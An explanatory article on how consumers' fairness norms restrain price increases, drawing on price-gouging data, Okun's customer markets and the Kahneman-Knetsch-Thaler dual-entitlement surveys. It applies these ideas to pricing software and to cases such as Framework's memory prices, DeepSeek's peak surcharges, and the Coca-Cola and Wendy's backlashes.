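# Consumer fairness norms as unwritten limits on price increases

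## How a norm that no law states can limit a price

Consumer fairness norms are customers' shared beliefs about when a seller may fairly raise a price. They can hold prices down even where the law would let a seller charge more. For example, 38 US states have anti-price-gouging laws, which forbid large increases on essential goods during a declared emergency, and the other 12 have no permanent law of that kind. A shop in one of those 12 states can lawfully double its price for flashlights on the day a blizzard arrives, when people need them and have no time to look elsewhere, but few shops do.

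Dinerstein, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects and Effectiveness of Emergency Price Controls During Natural Disasters*, tracked weekly sales at more than 60,000 American stores from 2006 to 2019. In the week of a hurricane, severe storm or snowstorm, those stores sold 88% more flashlights than usual, 37% more batteries and 24% more bottled water. Flashlight prices rose by about 8% on average and battery prices by about 2%. For most other goods, the estimates rule out a rise of even 1%. However, more than one in 30 stores raised flashlight prices by half or more.

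Fear of prosecution explains little of this restraint. Increases of 50% were at least as common in states with a gouging law as in states without one, and a search of court records found no case before 2020 in which a state penalised a retailer of such supplies. This comparison between states is rough, because many states passed their laws after a big disaster and may differ from the rest in other ways. The best predictor of a store's behaviour was the chain it belonged to, which suggests that headquarters decides. For example, before Hurricane Harvey reached Texas in 2017, Home Depot's command centre in Atlanta told managers to freeze prices and move plywood and generators to the front of the store, according to Fortune's *How Home Depot Braced for (and Profited From) Harvey’s Impact* (2017). Texas has a gouging law, so legal caution may have played some part there.

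Sellers may also keep prices steady for reasons unrelated to fairness. Gagnon and López-Salido (2014), in *Small Price Responses to Large Demand Shocks*, found that supermarkets hardly changed their prices around snowstorms and hurricanes, although the same stores changed the price of about 30% of their items in a typical week. They suggest that an extra unit costs a supermarket about the same to supply however busy it is, and that a storm may pass before a chain can react. Lack of time cannot fully explain the result, because sales at their sample of stores in New Orleans and Mississippi stayed about 20% above normal for months after Hurricane Katrina, yet the stores did not raise prices in response. The cost explanation is harder to rule out, since if costs are steady, competition between supermarkets would keep prices steady too.

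In 1920, the American West Coast ran severely short of gasoline. Standard Oil of California dominated the market and faced no price controls or threat of them, yet it rationed gasoline instead of raising the price. The company's confidential papers show that its officers worried about seeming unfair. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) recounts the case from the work of economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode.

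### What a pricing optimiser does

A pricing optimiser is software that picks the price it predicts will bring the most revenue or profit. From past sales it estimates how many units a shop would sell at each possible price. It then works out the revenue (price times units) or the profit at each one and selects the highest. For profit the formula is

profit = (p − c) × D(p)

where p is the price, c is the cost of supplying one more unit and D(p) is the number of units the software expects to sell at that price. The table uses invented figures for a shop that pays $6 for each flashlight.

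| Price | Predicted sales, ordinary week | Profit | Predicted sales, storm week | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 120 | $240 | 205 | $410 |
| $10 | 100 | $400 | 190 | $760 |
| $12 | 65 | $390 | 175 | $1,050 |
| $15 | 35 | $315 | 150 | $1,350 |
| $20 | 10 | $140 | 90 | $1,260 |

In an ordinary week the optimiser charges $10. In the storm week it charges $15, which earns the shop $590 more than $10 would. An optimiser that maximised revenue would set the same two prices.

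The most profitable price rises in the storm because buyers mind a higher price less. When the shop raises its price from $10 to $15, it loses 65% of its sales in an ordinary week but only 21% in the storm. If the storm only doubled every figure in the ordinary column, $10 would still be the most profitable price, provided the stock lasted. Scarcity can also raise it. If demand doubles at every price but the shop has only 100 flashlights, it makes a profit of $600 by selling them all at $12 and $630 by selling 70 at $15.

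Economists call this kind of event a demand shock, a change in how much customers want the good while the seller's costs stay the same. In January 2026, for example, winter storms led Americans to buy generators, snowblowers and gas cans, which helped raise sales at established Lowe's stores by 5.8% that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Home Improvement Stores Cite Sales Surge from Winter Storms* (2026). A cost shock is a change in what it costs the seller to supply the good. If the wholesale price of the flashlights rose from $6 to $8 in an ordinary week, the best price in the table would become $12.

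The optimiser uses the same calculation to raise the price in both cases, but the markup, which is the price divided by the cost of supplying one more unit, rises from 1.67 to 2.5 after the demand shock and falls to 1.5 after the cost shock. Customers care about that difference. In a survey by Kahneman and colleagues, 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm. From such answers, the researchers drew the principle of dual entitlement, which lets a seller raise prices to protect its usual profit but not to gain more at customers' expense.

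The pricing formula has no term for the fairness norm. Economists often model firms, Kahneman and colleagues wrote, "as if they were subject only to legal and budgetary constraints", and an optimiser uses that model to set actual prices. Many economists would defend those prices, because a higher price before a storm encourages suppliers to send more goods and leaves some on the shelf for late shoppers. KUNC's *Why economists love price gouging and why it's so rare* (2012) contrasts that argument with a shopping trip before a hurricane, when the grocery store charged its usual prices to people who would have paid double or triple.

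The debate involves three kinds of pricing that people often confuse. Dynamic pricing means changing prices often as demand, stock, time or rivals' prices change. Surge pricing is dynamic pricing that raises prices when demand peaks, as Uber does when a large event lets out. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, sets a price for one customer from data about that customer. Novak (2026), in *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*, interviewed two specialists who disagree about personalised pricing. George Slover of the Center for Democracy & Technology finds it disturbing that one shopper may pay more than another for the same thing. Paul Singer, a lawyer who spent two decades in consumer protection for the state of Texas, answers that loyalty programmes also use personal data, and give shoppers lower prices.

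### Okun's customer markets

The table treats each week as having no effect on the next. The American economist Arthur Okun based a theory on the opposite assumption. In *Inflation*, Okun (1975) distinguished auction markets, where the price moves until supply equals demand, from what he called customer markets, where sellers post prices and hope that buyers come back.

Okun gives the example of a city full of similar small hotels. A guest who was satisfied last time expects the same terms again and returns without looking around. Learning what other hotels offer takes time and trouble, and is hardly worth the effort while the usual hotel keeps its terms. When the hotel raises its price, more guests look around, and some find a better offer. An innkeeper who understands this will tend to leave the price alone even when demand goes up.

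A seller and a customer both gain from continuing to trade, and they have to divide that gain somehow. Okun argued that they rely on an implicit contract, an unwritten understanding that the seller will treat the customer "fairly". In practice, this usually means charging costs plus a customary margin. A firm can announce that higher costs force it to charge more, but Okun wrote that no firm can tell its customers that thanks to stronger demand "I am now in a position to capture a larger share" of the gain.

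Okun argued that customers react weakly to a price rise at first and much more strongly later, as word spreads and they start looking elsewhere. A software forecast of the 150 flashlight sales in the storm column could therefore be accurate and still mislead the shop, because the customers who bought at $15 may buy their batteries somewhere else in the spring. A price test, which tries different prices across customers, stores or periods and compares sales, would also miss such later losses if it ended after a week.

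In 1975 Okun admitted that his theory had "no empirical flesh". He gave some evidence in *The Invisible Handshake and the Inflationary Process* (Okun, 1980). Between May 1974 and March 1975, in a deep recession, the prices of industrial raw materials, which mostly trade on organised exchanges, fell by 15%. Over the same ten months producers raised the prices of finished consumer goods other than food and fuel by 10%, although demand was weak for both groups. The comparison fits the theory, but it cannot show that fear of angry customers caused the difference, since firms might base posted prices on costs out of habit or because changing prices is a nuisance.

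Okun expected the restraint to be strongest where quality and service vary from seller to seller, and weakest for standard goods. Sellers also have reason to hold back when they depend on repeat customers. Kahneman and colleagues quote a saying from the resort trade: "If you gouge them at Christmas, they won't be back in March." A car dealer has little such reason with a buyer who needs a new car once in ten years, although concern for reputation can have the same effect when buyers talk to each other.

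### Who enforces the norm

Customers do most of the enforcing of fairness norms, and some will pay to do it. When Kahneman and colleagues described a drugstore that raised its prices while its only competitor was temporarily closed, 68% of respondents said they would switch to a shop five minutes further away. Respondents give up nothing by saying this in a telephone survey, so the same researchers also ran an experiment with money. Students could split $12 evenly with a stranger who had earlier treated someone else unfairly, or split $10 evenly with a stranger who had been fair. About three-quarters gave up a dollar to avoid rewarding the unfair stranger.

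Other customers complain to the authorities. Holz, Jimenez Duran and Laguna-Müggenburg (2024), in *Estimating the distaste for price gouging with incentivized consumer reports*, measured how much people would pay to report sellers who had raised the price of protective equipment. More than 75% paid something, even when other buyers were willing to pay the higher price. A seller whose buyers accept a price increase may therefore still face objections from bystanders. Complaints often achieve little. Dinerstein and colleagues note that Florida's attorney general received over 1,300 complaints in the two weeks after Hurricane Ian in 2022 and obtained rebates for 100 customers.

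Customers can punish a seller by leaving only if they have an alternative. In an interview with Binghamton University about concert tickets, a scholar named Chatterjee pointed out that a rider who thinks Uber charges too much can take Lyft or a taxi, while a fan who objects to the price of a Bruce Springsteen ticket has no substitute. A dominant seller therefore has less to fear from its customers and relatively more to fear from the press and lawmakers.

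Journalists expose prices that no single shopper could compare. One investigation found that Target's app showed a 55-inch television at $499 to a shopper inside the store and $599 to a similar shopper in the car park. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reported that the New York City Council cited this investigation when it considered a ban on surveillance pricing.

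Rivals can profit from a seller's bad reputation by promising to behave better. In May 2025 Home Depot said that it did not plan to raise prices because of new American tariffs, while Walmart and other retailers said they would pass the cost on, according to CNN's *Home Depot plans to keep prices stable in the face of tariffs* (2025). Tariffs are a cost shock, and customers forgive price increases most readily when costs have risen. A rival that makes the same promise during a demand shock can more easily win customers from sellers that raise prices.

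Finally, legislators can turn the norm into law. Many price-gouging statutes began this way after a disaster, and the same is happening with personalised pricing. New York City's council voted 44 to 5 in November 2026 to ban the practice (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). The city will be able to fine a company up to $1,000 per transaction. *New York City bans surveillance pricing* (Berthiaume, 2026) lists a narrower ban in Seattle, which covers large grocery retailers, and state laws in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey; a New York State bill awaits the governor's decision by 31 December. New Jersey also imposed a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels (PYMNTS, 2026, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*). The New York City bill allows loyalty programmes and other open discounts. It targets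 prices that differ between consumers, so a shop that charged everybody $15 for a flashlight in a storm would be limited only by the unwritten norm and any state gouging law.

Some sellers may also hold back because the people who run them want to be fair, whereas pricing software has no such restraint unless someone builds it in. Kahneman and colleagues asked people how many mechanics out of ten would save a customer money by repairing a part when they could profit by replacing it. The average answer was 3.6 for a regular customer and 3.7 for a tourist who would never return. The survey measured beliefs about mechanics rather than their behaviour, but the answers suggest that the public does not attribute honest dealing to fear of losing customers.

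### Predicting, learning and checking

Anyone who lets software set prices under such a norm has three tasks. One is to predict, before a price goes live, whether customers will call it unfair. Okun's theory explains why customers might punish an increase, but it does not predict whether they will object to a specific one, such as an extra $5 for a shovel.

That judgement needs evidence, so researchers also have to learn the norm from what people say and do. They can ask survey respondents to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of a seller's action, as fair or unfair, or they can study the prices that sellers chose in the past. The evidence also goes out of date. Kahneman and colleagues observed that terms people at first find unfair may in time become normal. Econlib (2017) made a similar point, using the charge that Stockholm introduced in 2006 for driving into the city centre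 to argue against the idea that dislike of surge pricing is hard-wired.

The seller still has to check each price against the norm before customers see it. A shopkeeper with a price gun does this without thinking, but a supermarket chain that changes almost a third of its prices every week cannot count on a manager to notice that the price of one flashlight rose from $10 to $15 on the morning of a storm.

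## The rules people use to judge a price increase

The standard evidence on which price increases people object to comes from telephone surveys that Kahneman and colleagues ran in Toronto and Vancouver between May 1984 and July 1985. Interviewers called randomly selected residents and described something that a shop, landlord or employer had done. Respondents rated the action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The researchers merged the two favourable ratings into "acceptable" and the two unfavourable ones into "unfair".

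Many of the questions came in pairs that differed in one detail. No respondent heard both questions in a pair, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other.

| What the seller does | Share who called it unfair |
|---|---|
| A landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job close to the house, and adds $40 a month to the new lease | 91% |
| A hardware store raises snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm | 82% |
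| A grocer raises the price of peanut butter already in stock when the wholesale price goes up | 79% |
| A grocery chain charges 5% more in the one town where it has no competitor | 76% |
| A store auctions a scarce doll a week before Christmas | 74% |
| A car dealer charges $200 above list price during a shortage | 71% |
| A grocer adds 25% to the price of a scarce kind of apple | 63% |
| A factory keeps its price at $200 when a table becomes $20 cheaper to make | 47% |
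| A car dealer ends a $200 discount during a shortage | 42% |
| A landlord raises the rent to cover higher costs, and the tenant would have to move | 25% |
| A grocer pays 30 cents more for each lettuce and charges 30 cents more | 21% |
| A factory cuts its price by $20 when a table becomes $40 cheaper to make | 21% |

Between 100 and 157 people answered each question, so chance alone could shift a result near 50% by almost ten percentage points. The results for the shovels and the peanut butter are too close to tell apart, but the gap between the shovels and the lettuce is far too large to be due to chance. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat, 2019) lists later surveys in Switzerland, Germany and the Netherlands with similar results.

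### Dual entitlement

Kahneman and colleagues explained the answers by two entitlements that people seem to recognise. Customers are entitled to the terms of the reference transaction, the earlier or usual deal against which they judge the new price. The price in that deal is the reference price. The seller is entitled to its reference profit, the profit it made on the same deal.

Under dual entitlement, a seller may override the customers' claim only to protect its reference profit. It may then protect all of that profit by passing the whole loss on to customers.

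For a single item whose cost has changed, the principle comes down to a short formula:

highest fair price = p₀ + max(0, c₁ − c₀)

where p₀ is the reference price, c₀ is what the item cost the seller in the reference transaction and c₁ is what it costs now. The last term adds any rise in cost and ignores any fall. Demand appears nowhere in the formula, although it drives the optimiser's choice. The next table applies both to the invented flashlight shop, which normally buys at $6 and sells at $10. The third column shows a rival rule, cost plus, which allows the seller its cost and a fixed margin, here $4.

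| Situation | Optimiser's price | Fair price under cost plus | Highest fair price under dual entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week, cost $6 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Ordinary week, cost rises to $8 | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| Ordinary week, cost falls to $4 | $10 | $8 | $10 |
| Storm, cost $6 | $15 | $10 | $10 |
| Storm, cost rises to $8 | $20 | $12 | $12 |

The software and the norm both give a price of $12 after the ordinary cost increase only because of the sales figures in this example. With other figures, the software might pass on more or less than the extra $2. In a storm the two prices differ, and the gap is wider if costs rise too, when the shop can justify only $2 of a $10 increase.

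### What happens when costs fall

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler initially expected the public to judge prices by cost plus, but their data contradicted this. Cost plus and dual entitlement lead to the same judgment when costs rise, so only falling costs can distinguish them, as in the two questions about the table factory. In one, the factory saves $40 a table and cuts the price by $20, which 79% found acceptable. In the other, it saves $20 and leaves the price unchanged, which 53% found acceptable. The factory keeps an extra $20 a table in both cases, so people following cost plus should have found both unacceptable.

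A larger test gave the same result. In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) collected 975 responses about a table that sold for $150 and had become $20 cheaper to supply. They asked whether fairness required a lower price and, if so, what price. When a store or wholesaler got the table more cheaply, only about a third of respondents named $130 or less, as cost-plus pricing would require, and about half required no reduction. Even more respondents, 63%, would let a carpenter working alone keep the whole saving.

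Other researchers have found less tolerance for stores that keep a higher price after their costs fall. Eyster and colleagues describe a survey of 189 American business students about a rug that a department store buys for $100 and sells for $200. The cost rises to $120 and the price to $220, and then the cost falls back to $100. On a scale from −3 (extremely unfair) to +3 (extremely fair), students rated a store that returned to $200 at +2.3 on average and a store that stayed at $220 at −0.4. This conflicts with dual entitlement less than it appears to, because the store had justified $220 by a cost that no longer existed, and a customer who still treated $200 as the reference price would expect the store to return to it. The students had also heard that stores normally charge double their cost, which invites people to judge a fair price by adding a markup to the seller's cost.

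In a survey by the economist James Konow, which Eyster and colleagues also cite, the average fair price for a $150 table after a $20 saving was $138. Such averages can hide disagreement. In the Toronto survey, the average fair price for the factory's table was about $143, although almost half the respondents required no price cut.

Kellogg Insight's *What Do Customers Pay When Wholesale Prices Change* reports that retail prices rose after 70% of wholesale increases but fell after only 9% of wholesale decreases. Managers may believe that customers will tolerate this, but they may also have other reasons. Chen, Bolton and colleagues (2020) found in *Dual Entitlement Revisited* that people in collectivist cultures judge it less fair to raise prices when costs rise without lowering them when costs fall.

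The Toronto survey also showed that asking people to compare two cases can produce a preference that doesn't appear when they judge one case alone. The researchers asked each person about a saving from cheaper materials and about the same saving from a better way of making the table. Two-thirds named the same fair price for both. Of those who distinguished them, 62% wanted a lower price when the materials had become cheaper. This preference disappeared when the researchers compared the first answers of groups that had started with different questions. Kahneman and colleagues call a rule weak if people apply it only when they see the cases side by side. Their example is a choice between a week in Paris and a week in Paris plus one dollar. Everyone would choose the second, but people who saw only one of the prizes would value it the same whether or not it included the dollar.

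People who design pricing rules constantly compare cases, so they may overrate distinctions that a shopper looking at one price would never draw. They could also underrate distinctions, because a journalist who prints two prices side by side gives readers the comparison that the shopper lacked.

### Which costs a seller may pass on

Most people think sellers may pass on a cost increase in full, even when the higher price hurts the buyer. One survey question described a landlord who raises the rent to cover higher costs, knowing that the tenant lives on a fixed income and would have to move. Of the respondents, 39% called the increase completely fair and another 36% called it acceptable. They cannot have been favoring people in their own position, since a random sample of adults contains far more tenants and shoppers than landlords and grocers.

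However, people accept a cost as a reason for a higher price only if it comes from the product being sold. Respondents thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent to make up for income lost elsewhere, but 62% accepted a higher rent in one of two otherwise identical buildings if its foundation had cost more to build.

The peanut butter question shows how literally people apply this rule. A grocer with several months' supply hears that the wholesale price has gone up and immediately raises the price of the jars in stock. Respondents looked at what the grocer had paid for those jars, and 79% objected. Most economists would see nothing wrong, because each jar sold will cost more to replace. A pricing optimiser also normally uses replacement cost, so it would raise the price of old stock as soon as a supplier's new price list arrived. A seller can prevent this by having the software use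 what the seller paid for its current stock.

Customers can rarely see a seller's costs. Eyster and colleagues argue that people who see a higher price underestimate how much costs have risen and attribute part of the increase to a higher profit margin. If so, even a seller that passes on only its extra cost will cause some resentment unless it explains the increase. The French bakers' trade union publishes a detailed breakdown of the cost of a loaf for this reason. In a telephone survey of 40 Americans about a new 25-cent charge at cash machines, 58% called the charge fair when a cost increase justified it, compared with 29% when nothing did. The sample is tiny, but the difference is in the direction that dual entitlement predicts.

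### Shortages, missing competitors and captive customers

In the remaining cases near the top of the first table, the seller's costs have not changed, but customers need the seller more than they did before, or more than customers elsewhere do. A blizzard makes a $15 shovel worth much more than $15 to its buyer, but respondents thought the hardware store should not raise the price to capture any of that extra value.

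Sympathy for people in trouble explains only part of this. The scarce apples were Red Delicious, and the shops had plenty of other varieties, yet 63% of respondents objected to the higher price. A majority also thought it unfair for a popular restaurant to charge $5 extra for a Saturday night reservation. Eyster and colleagues cite a study of 72 students in Florida in which 86% called a price increase unfair when hardship had raised demand, and 69% did when demand had risen for ordinary reasons.

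The grocery chain in the fourth row charged 5% more in the town where it faced no competition, although its costs and sales volume there were the same as elsewhere. Other respondents heard that the chain charged 10% or 15% more, and their answers did not differ significantly. A small increase may go unnoticed, but capping software's price increases at a few per cent may not prevent objections from customers who learn of them. The drugstore that 68% of respondents said they would stop using had exploited a similar lack of competition.

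In one survey question, a landlord had already decided on a new rent, then added $40 a month when he learned that his tenant had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to move. The extra amount was modest, but 91% of respondents called it unfair. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that deliberately exploiting one person's special dependence offends people more than anything else they asked about. Software that sets personalised prices could do the same thing without anyone intending it, by charging more to customers whose data suggested they had no practical alternative.

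### Auctions and goods that people can resell

One survey asked about a store that had been sold out of Cabbage Patch dolls for a month. American and Canadian shops could not keep these dolls in stock in the mid-1980s. In the survey's scenario, staff found one doll in a storeroom, and the managers announced that they would sell it to the highest bidder. Almost three-quarters of respondents called this unfair. The share fell to 21% when the question added that the proceeds would go to UNICEF, the UN children's fund. The winning bidder pays just as much either way, so the objection must be mostly to the store's profit.

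In the companion paper, 191 Vancouver residents ranked three ways of selling scarce football tickets by fairness. Of these residents, 68% ranked a queue as the fairest, 28% a lottery and 4% an auction, and three-quarters put the auction last. Ranking the methods by economic efficiency would reverse the order, because an auction gives the tickets to those who will pay most for them, while a queue wastes everyone's time.

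People do not object to every market price. They do not accuse a homeowner of gouging for accepting the best offer, and they admire an investor who sells shares at twice their price a month ago. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that sellers may charge whatever the market will bear for goods with an active resale market, especially goods held as a store of value. A buyer who could resell a painting for the same sum does not seem to have lost anything. The researchers drew this exception from everyday examples and reported no survey figures for it. Its limits are also unclear, since football tickets are resold too, yet the researchers count them among the goods for which people resent a market price.

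### A surcharge and a withdrawn discount

Two of the questions describe a popular car that customers must wait two months for. In one version, the dealer has been selling at list price and now charges $200 more. In the other, he has been selling at $200 below list price and now charges list price. Both changes raise the price by $200, but 71% of respondents called the surcharge unfair, compared with only 42% for the withdrawn discount.

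Kahneman and colleagues trace the difference to the reference price. If a dealer has always charged the list price, that is clearly the usual price, and adding $200 is a loss to the customer. When a dealer ends a discount, some people still regard the list price as normal and see the change as the end of a bonus. Responses about wages followed the same pattern. When a company whose business had stopped growing cut pay by 10%, 61% of respondents called it unfair, but only 20% objected when a similar company cancelled a yearly bonus of 10%.

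The researchers predicted from this that sellers would lower prices through temporary discounts rather than by cutting the list price, because ending a discount causes less trouble than raising a price. They expected temporary surcharges to be especially unpopular, because a surcharge never lasts long enough to become the normal price.

The survey offers only limited support for setting a high list price and discounting from it most of the year. Four in ten people still objected to the dealer who ended his discount, and the question did not specify how long he had offered it. Customers who almost never pay the list price have little reason to think of it as the usual price.

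### Five questions to ask of a proposed increase

These findings give a seller five things to ask, in this order, about any price that a person or a program proposes:

1. What is the reference price? It is normally the latest price this customer paid, unless the seller clearly called that price temporary. A new customer will look at the posted price or at what competitors charge.
2. Did this item's costs rise? Count what the seller paid for the units it is about to sell. An increase no larger than the rise in cost will usually pass.
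3. Who gains from the rest? If the seller would earn more on each unit than it did at the reference price, expect most people to object. If a charity gets the money, expect far fewer objections.
4. Does the increase exploit a shortage or one person's dependence? In the 1986 results, between 63% and 82% objected to sellers who raised a price because goods were scarce, and 91% when a landlord took advantage of one tenant's circumstances.
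5. Can customers read it as a withdrawn discount? This softens the reaction but does not remove it.

The reference price comes first because every later answer depends on it, but it is harder to establish than it looks because it depends on the relationship between the two parties. In surveys on wages, 83% of respondents thought it unfair for a photocopying shop to cut its employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour after unemployment rose and similar shops began hiring at $7. Only 27% objected if the employee left and the owner hired a replacement at $7. Similarly, many people would let a landlord ask a new tenant for an increase that they would call unfair for a tenant renewing a lease. For software, this means the same price can be fair to a new customer and unfair to an existing one.

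The reference price also depends on who is selling. In an experiment that the companion paper describes, people imagined lying on a hot beach while a friend fetched them a beer. The typical respondent would pay up to $2.65 for a beer from a fancy hotel, but only $1.50 for the same beer from a run-down grocery store.

*Reference-Dependent Pricing* (Xu, 2026) reports a field experiment that varied the prices in more than 800 vending machines for three to six months, then gave all the machines the same discounted prices. The prices customers had paid earlier still affected how much they bought at the common prices. The number of customers also dropped right after a price increase and then recovered over time. The experiment measured purchases, not whether customers thought the prices were fair.

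### Applying the questions to Framework's memory prices

In July 2026, during a worldwide shortage of memory chips, the laptop maker Framework raised memory prices for its Laptop 13 Pro almost overnight. A 32-gigabyte module went from $439 to $800, an increase of 82%, and a 64-gigabyte module went from $849 to $1,600, an increase of 88%, according to TechSpot's *Framework nearly doubles Laptop 13 Pro memory prices overnight* (2026). This looks like a larger version of the snow shovel price increase.

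The reference prices for anyone following the product were $439 and $849. Customers who had already ordered a laptop had a stronger claim to those prices because they had agreed on a price with Framework. Framework did not charge these customers more.

Framework's costs had risen. In *Navigating the volatile silicon market*, a series of posts on the company's website, Patel (2026) told customers that the supplier now wanted more than twice as much for the modules as before. Framework used the modules it already had for existing orders. It also kept the old price on the 16-gigabyte module while cheaper stock lasted, which is consistent with the answers to the peanut butter question.

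For some other parts, the company charges the average cost of its old and new stock. A seller with ten modules that cost $100 and ten that cost $200 would charge $150 for each, and take in the same total as if it had sold the old ones at $100 and the new ones at $200. No question in the 1986 surveys covers averaging, and someone applying the peanut butter result strictly might object that the first ten customers paid too much.

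On the question of who gains, Patel stated that the new module prices were below what Framework would now pay. If so, the increase did not restore the company's reference profit. Framework also did not take advantage of customers who lacked alternatives. Buyers could cancel an order for a full refund, and the company told customers to buy DDR5, another kind of memory, elsewhere if they found a better deal. The increase could not be seen as the end of a discount, since the old prices were ordinary ones, but that hardly matters when the answers to the other questions are so favourable.

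The answers to the five questions therefore predict that most customers would accept the new prices if they believed what Framework told them about its costs. Its monthly posts about supplier prices make that account easier to believe. So does what it did in September, when it found a cheaper batch of modules, lowered its prices and refunded the difference to customers who had already paid more. About half the respondents in the table surveys would not have required a price cut.

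The questions don't cover one likely source of anger. Framework had too few large modules, so it gave some customers who had ordered 64 gigabytes a 32-gigabyte module instead, at the old 32-gigabyte price. These customers avoided the price increase but didn't get the product they had chosen. Under dual entitlement, customers are entitled to all the terms of the reference transaction, so a seller has to consider changes in what they get as well as what they pay.

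People could also judge Framework's suppliers quite differently. Patel attributes the shortage to demand that far exceeds supply. A memory maker whose own costs had barely moved would be like the grocer with the scarce apples, even though its price increase really did raise Framework's costs.

### Where the questions give no clear answer

People who share all these rules can still disagree about a particular price, most often because they start from different reference prices. One example is the 2026 pricing of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that sells access to its AI models and charges by the token, a short piece of text. In May it announced a "permanent" 75% discount on its V4 models, and in June it told customers that it would double the price at busy hours (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). In August it made a much larger increase,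 raising the price of a million tokens of output from the V4-Pro model from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and to half that at other times (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*).

For a customer who had been paying $0.87, the new peak price is more than four and a half times as high. However, if $0.87 was the price after the 75% discount, the original price was about $3.48, and the new peak price is 14% above it. By that comparison, DeepSeek mostly withdrew a discount, and its off-peak customers still pay less than the original price. A customer who looks at competitors could consider even the peak price a bargain, since Anthropic charges $50 for the same amount of output from its Fable 5 model.

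The survey findings favour $0.87 as the reference price. People usually adopt the latest price as their reference unless the seller called it temporary, and DeepSeek had called it permanent. The company also did not attribute the increase to higher costs. It said that it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", which to a customer means charging more when many people want the service. However, Kahneman and colleagues found that people mind an increase that isn't due to higher costs less when competitors have raised their prices first. DeepSeek's competitors already charged more, though that is not quite the same.

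The off-peak price is a fourth possible reference price. The researchers predicted that resort hotel guests would take the low-season rate as the reference and conclude that the hotel must be making an unfair profit at Christmas. A DeepSeek customer could likewise reason that if the company can afford to charge $1.98 at night, $3.96 in the daytime is too much. When there are several possible reference prices, a seller should expect its critics to choose the lowest one.

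The evidence is also limited for increases with more than one cause. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked about sellers who passed on a cost and sellers who exploited demand, but never about a seller who did both at once. Under dual entitlement, the flashlight shop may raise its price from $10 to $12 when a storm raises demand and the wholesale price goes up by $2. Nobody asked respondents whether a shop that charged $13 would be blamed for the whole $3 increase or only for the $1 above its added cost.

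Answers about wages suggest that people may be more willing to accept a price increase from a seller in financial trouble. When a company that was making money cut its workers' pay by 5% because others would do the job for less, 77% of respondents called it unfair. When the company was losing money, only 32% did. The researchers reported no matching question about a shop that raised its prices to avoid bankruptcy.

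Eyster and colleagues note that almost all the experiments describe the cost of one more unit and leave out fixed costs, such as research or a data centre, which do not depend on the number of units sold. They suspect that the public ignores fixed costs too. People who are angry about the price of a pill seldom mention what it cost to develop. Similarly, few complaints about surge pricing mentioned that Uber had never reported a profit at the time.

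## Coca-Cola in 1999 and Wendy's in 2024: backlash before any price changed

Customers can object to a price before anyone has paid it. Coca-Cola in 1999 and the hamburger chain Wendy's in 2024 each talked about technology that could raise prices when demand rose, and both faced a public backlash before changing any prices. Both companies then complained that people had misunderstood them.

### Coca-Cola's temperature-sensitive vending machine

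In October 1999 the Brazilian news magazine Veja ran an interview with Douglas Ivester, Coca-Cola's chairman and chief executive. "Coca-Cola is a product whose utility varies from moment to moment," he said, according to CNNfn's *Coke price rises with heat* (1999). His example was a championship final in the summer heat, when people want a cold drink more than usual. He argued that "it is fair that it should be more expensive" then, and that a new vending machine would "simply make this process automatic". The last two quotations are from the South China Morning Post's *Coke left looking dumb over smart-vendor tests*. Veja is published in Portuguese, so they may have been translated into Portuguese and back into English.

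The machine needed little more than a temperature sensor and a computer chip. Coca-Cola had been looking at the idea for more than a year. A can from a vending machine cost about 75 cents at the time. A supermarket price war had cut into the company's profits but had hardly affected vending machines. The company was also discussing machines that would respond to demand at a particular location, which could mean a lower price in an office building in the evening.

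It is unclear how far the tests had gone. Ivester told Veja that the company had tried the machine in Japan. Coca-Cola's headquarters said no such machines were in use, and its spokesman Rob Baskin said the company had not placed the technology in any consumer market. Both accounts could be true if the Japanese trial took place away from customers. A director at a modem company said some vending machines in Japan already changed prices with the outdoor temperature, but he did not link them to Coca-Cola.

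The Financial Times reported on the interview on 28 October, and rivals and reporters reacted at once. "We think machines that raise prices in hot weather exploit consumers," said Jeff Brown, a spokesman for Pepsi. One drinks executive wondered whether the next machine would X-ray people's pockets to see how much change they had. A stock analyst welcomed the idea because vending was already the most profitable way to sell soft drinks and hot-weather pricing would make it more so.

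Baskin first told reporters that higher prices were something "we don't see happening any time soon, if ever". The company then denied any plan to vary prices. It said it was exploring technology that could "improve product availability, promotional activity" and give buyers "an interactive experience".

### Wendy's earnings call

Kirk Tanner became chief executive of Wendy's on 5 February 2024. Ten days later he presented the company's annual results to investors. According to MarketBeat's *Wendy's Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, he said Wendy's would spend about $20 million to put digital menu boards in all its company-run American restaurants by the end of 2025, and about $10 million more on improving the boards across the whole chain. As early as 2025, Tanner said, "we will begin testing more enhanced features like dynamic pricing and daypart offerings". A daypart is a stretch of the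 day such as breakfast or late evening. In the same sentence, he mentioned menu changes made by AI and "suggestive selling", or prompting customers to add something to an order.

Eleven analysts asked questions after the presentation, mostly about breakfast, new restaurants and profit margins. None asked about dynamic pricing. Ruggless (2024) reported the plan in the trade press the same day, under the headline *Wendy's expects to test dynamic pricing and daypart offers in 2025*, but there was no outcry.

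Quartz's *The Wendy's surge pricing blunder was a PR dumpster fire* dates the sharp rise in coverage to Monday 26 February, eleven days after the call. Fox Business, the New York Post and local outlets ran the story that day. According to ABC News' *Wendy's addresses 'dynamic pricing' comments, says it won't raise menu prices* (2024), a Wendy's spokesperson confirmed to Food & Wine that the company would test dynamic pricing, and said that it could let Wendy's "be competitive and flexible with pricing".

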